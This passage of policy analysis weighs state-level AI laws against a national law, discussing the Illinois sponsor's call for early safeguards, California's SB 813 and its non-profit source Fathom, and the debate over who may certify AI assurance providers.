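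Supporters of state laws argue that waiting is too dangerous. The sponsor of the Illinois law, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, wants safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. States can act while Congress is stuck, and they can learn from one another's mistakes. But a company may face different auditors and definitions in every state. That is a good reason to pass a national law, but a weaker reason to have no audits until Congress agrees.

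Others, including Schellman's chief executive and the evaluation groups behind the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, think the most urgent task is to define who may provide AI assurance. Many of them assess AI for a living and would benefit from such rules. Strict entry rules can protect customers from bad assessors, but they can also make it harder for new firms to compete with established ones. SB 813 also has an interested backer. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source.

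The argument is more persuasive because some likely customers agree with part of it. BSA represents software companies, which would have to pay for assessments and have little reason to want more of them. Yet it told California that any system of independent verification depends on the quality of the assessing organisations, and that the state needed to ensure they were competent.
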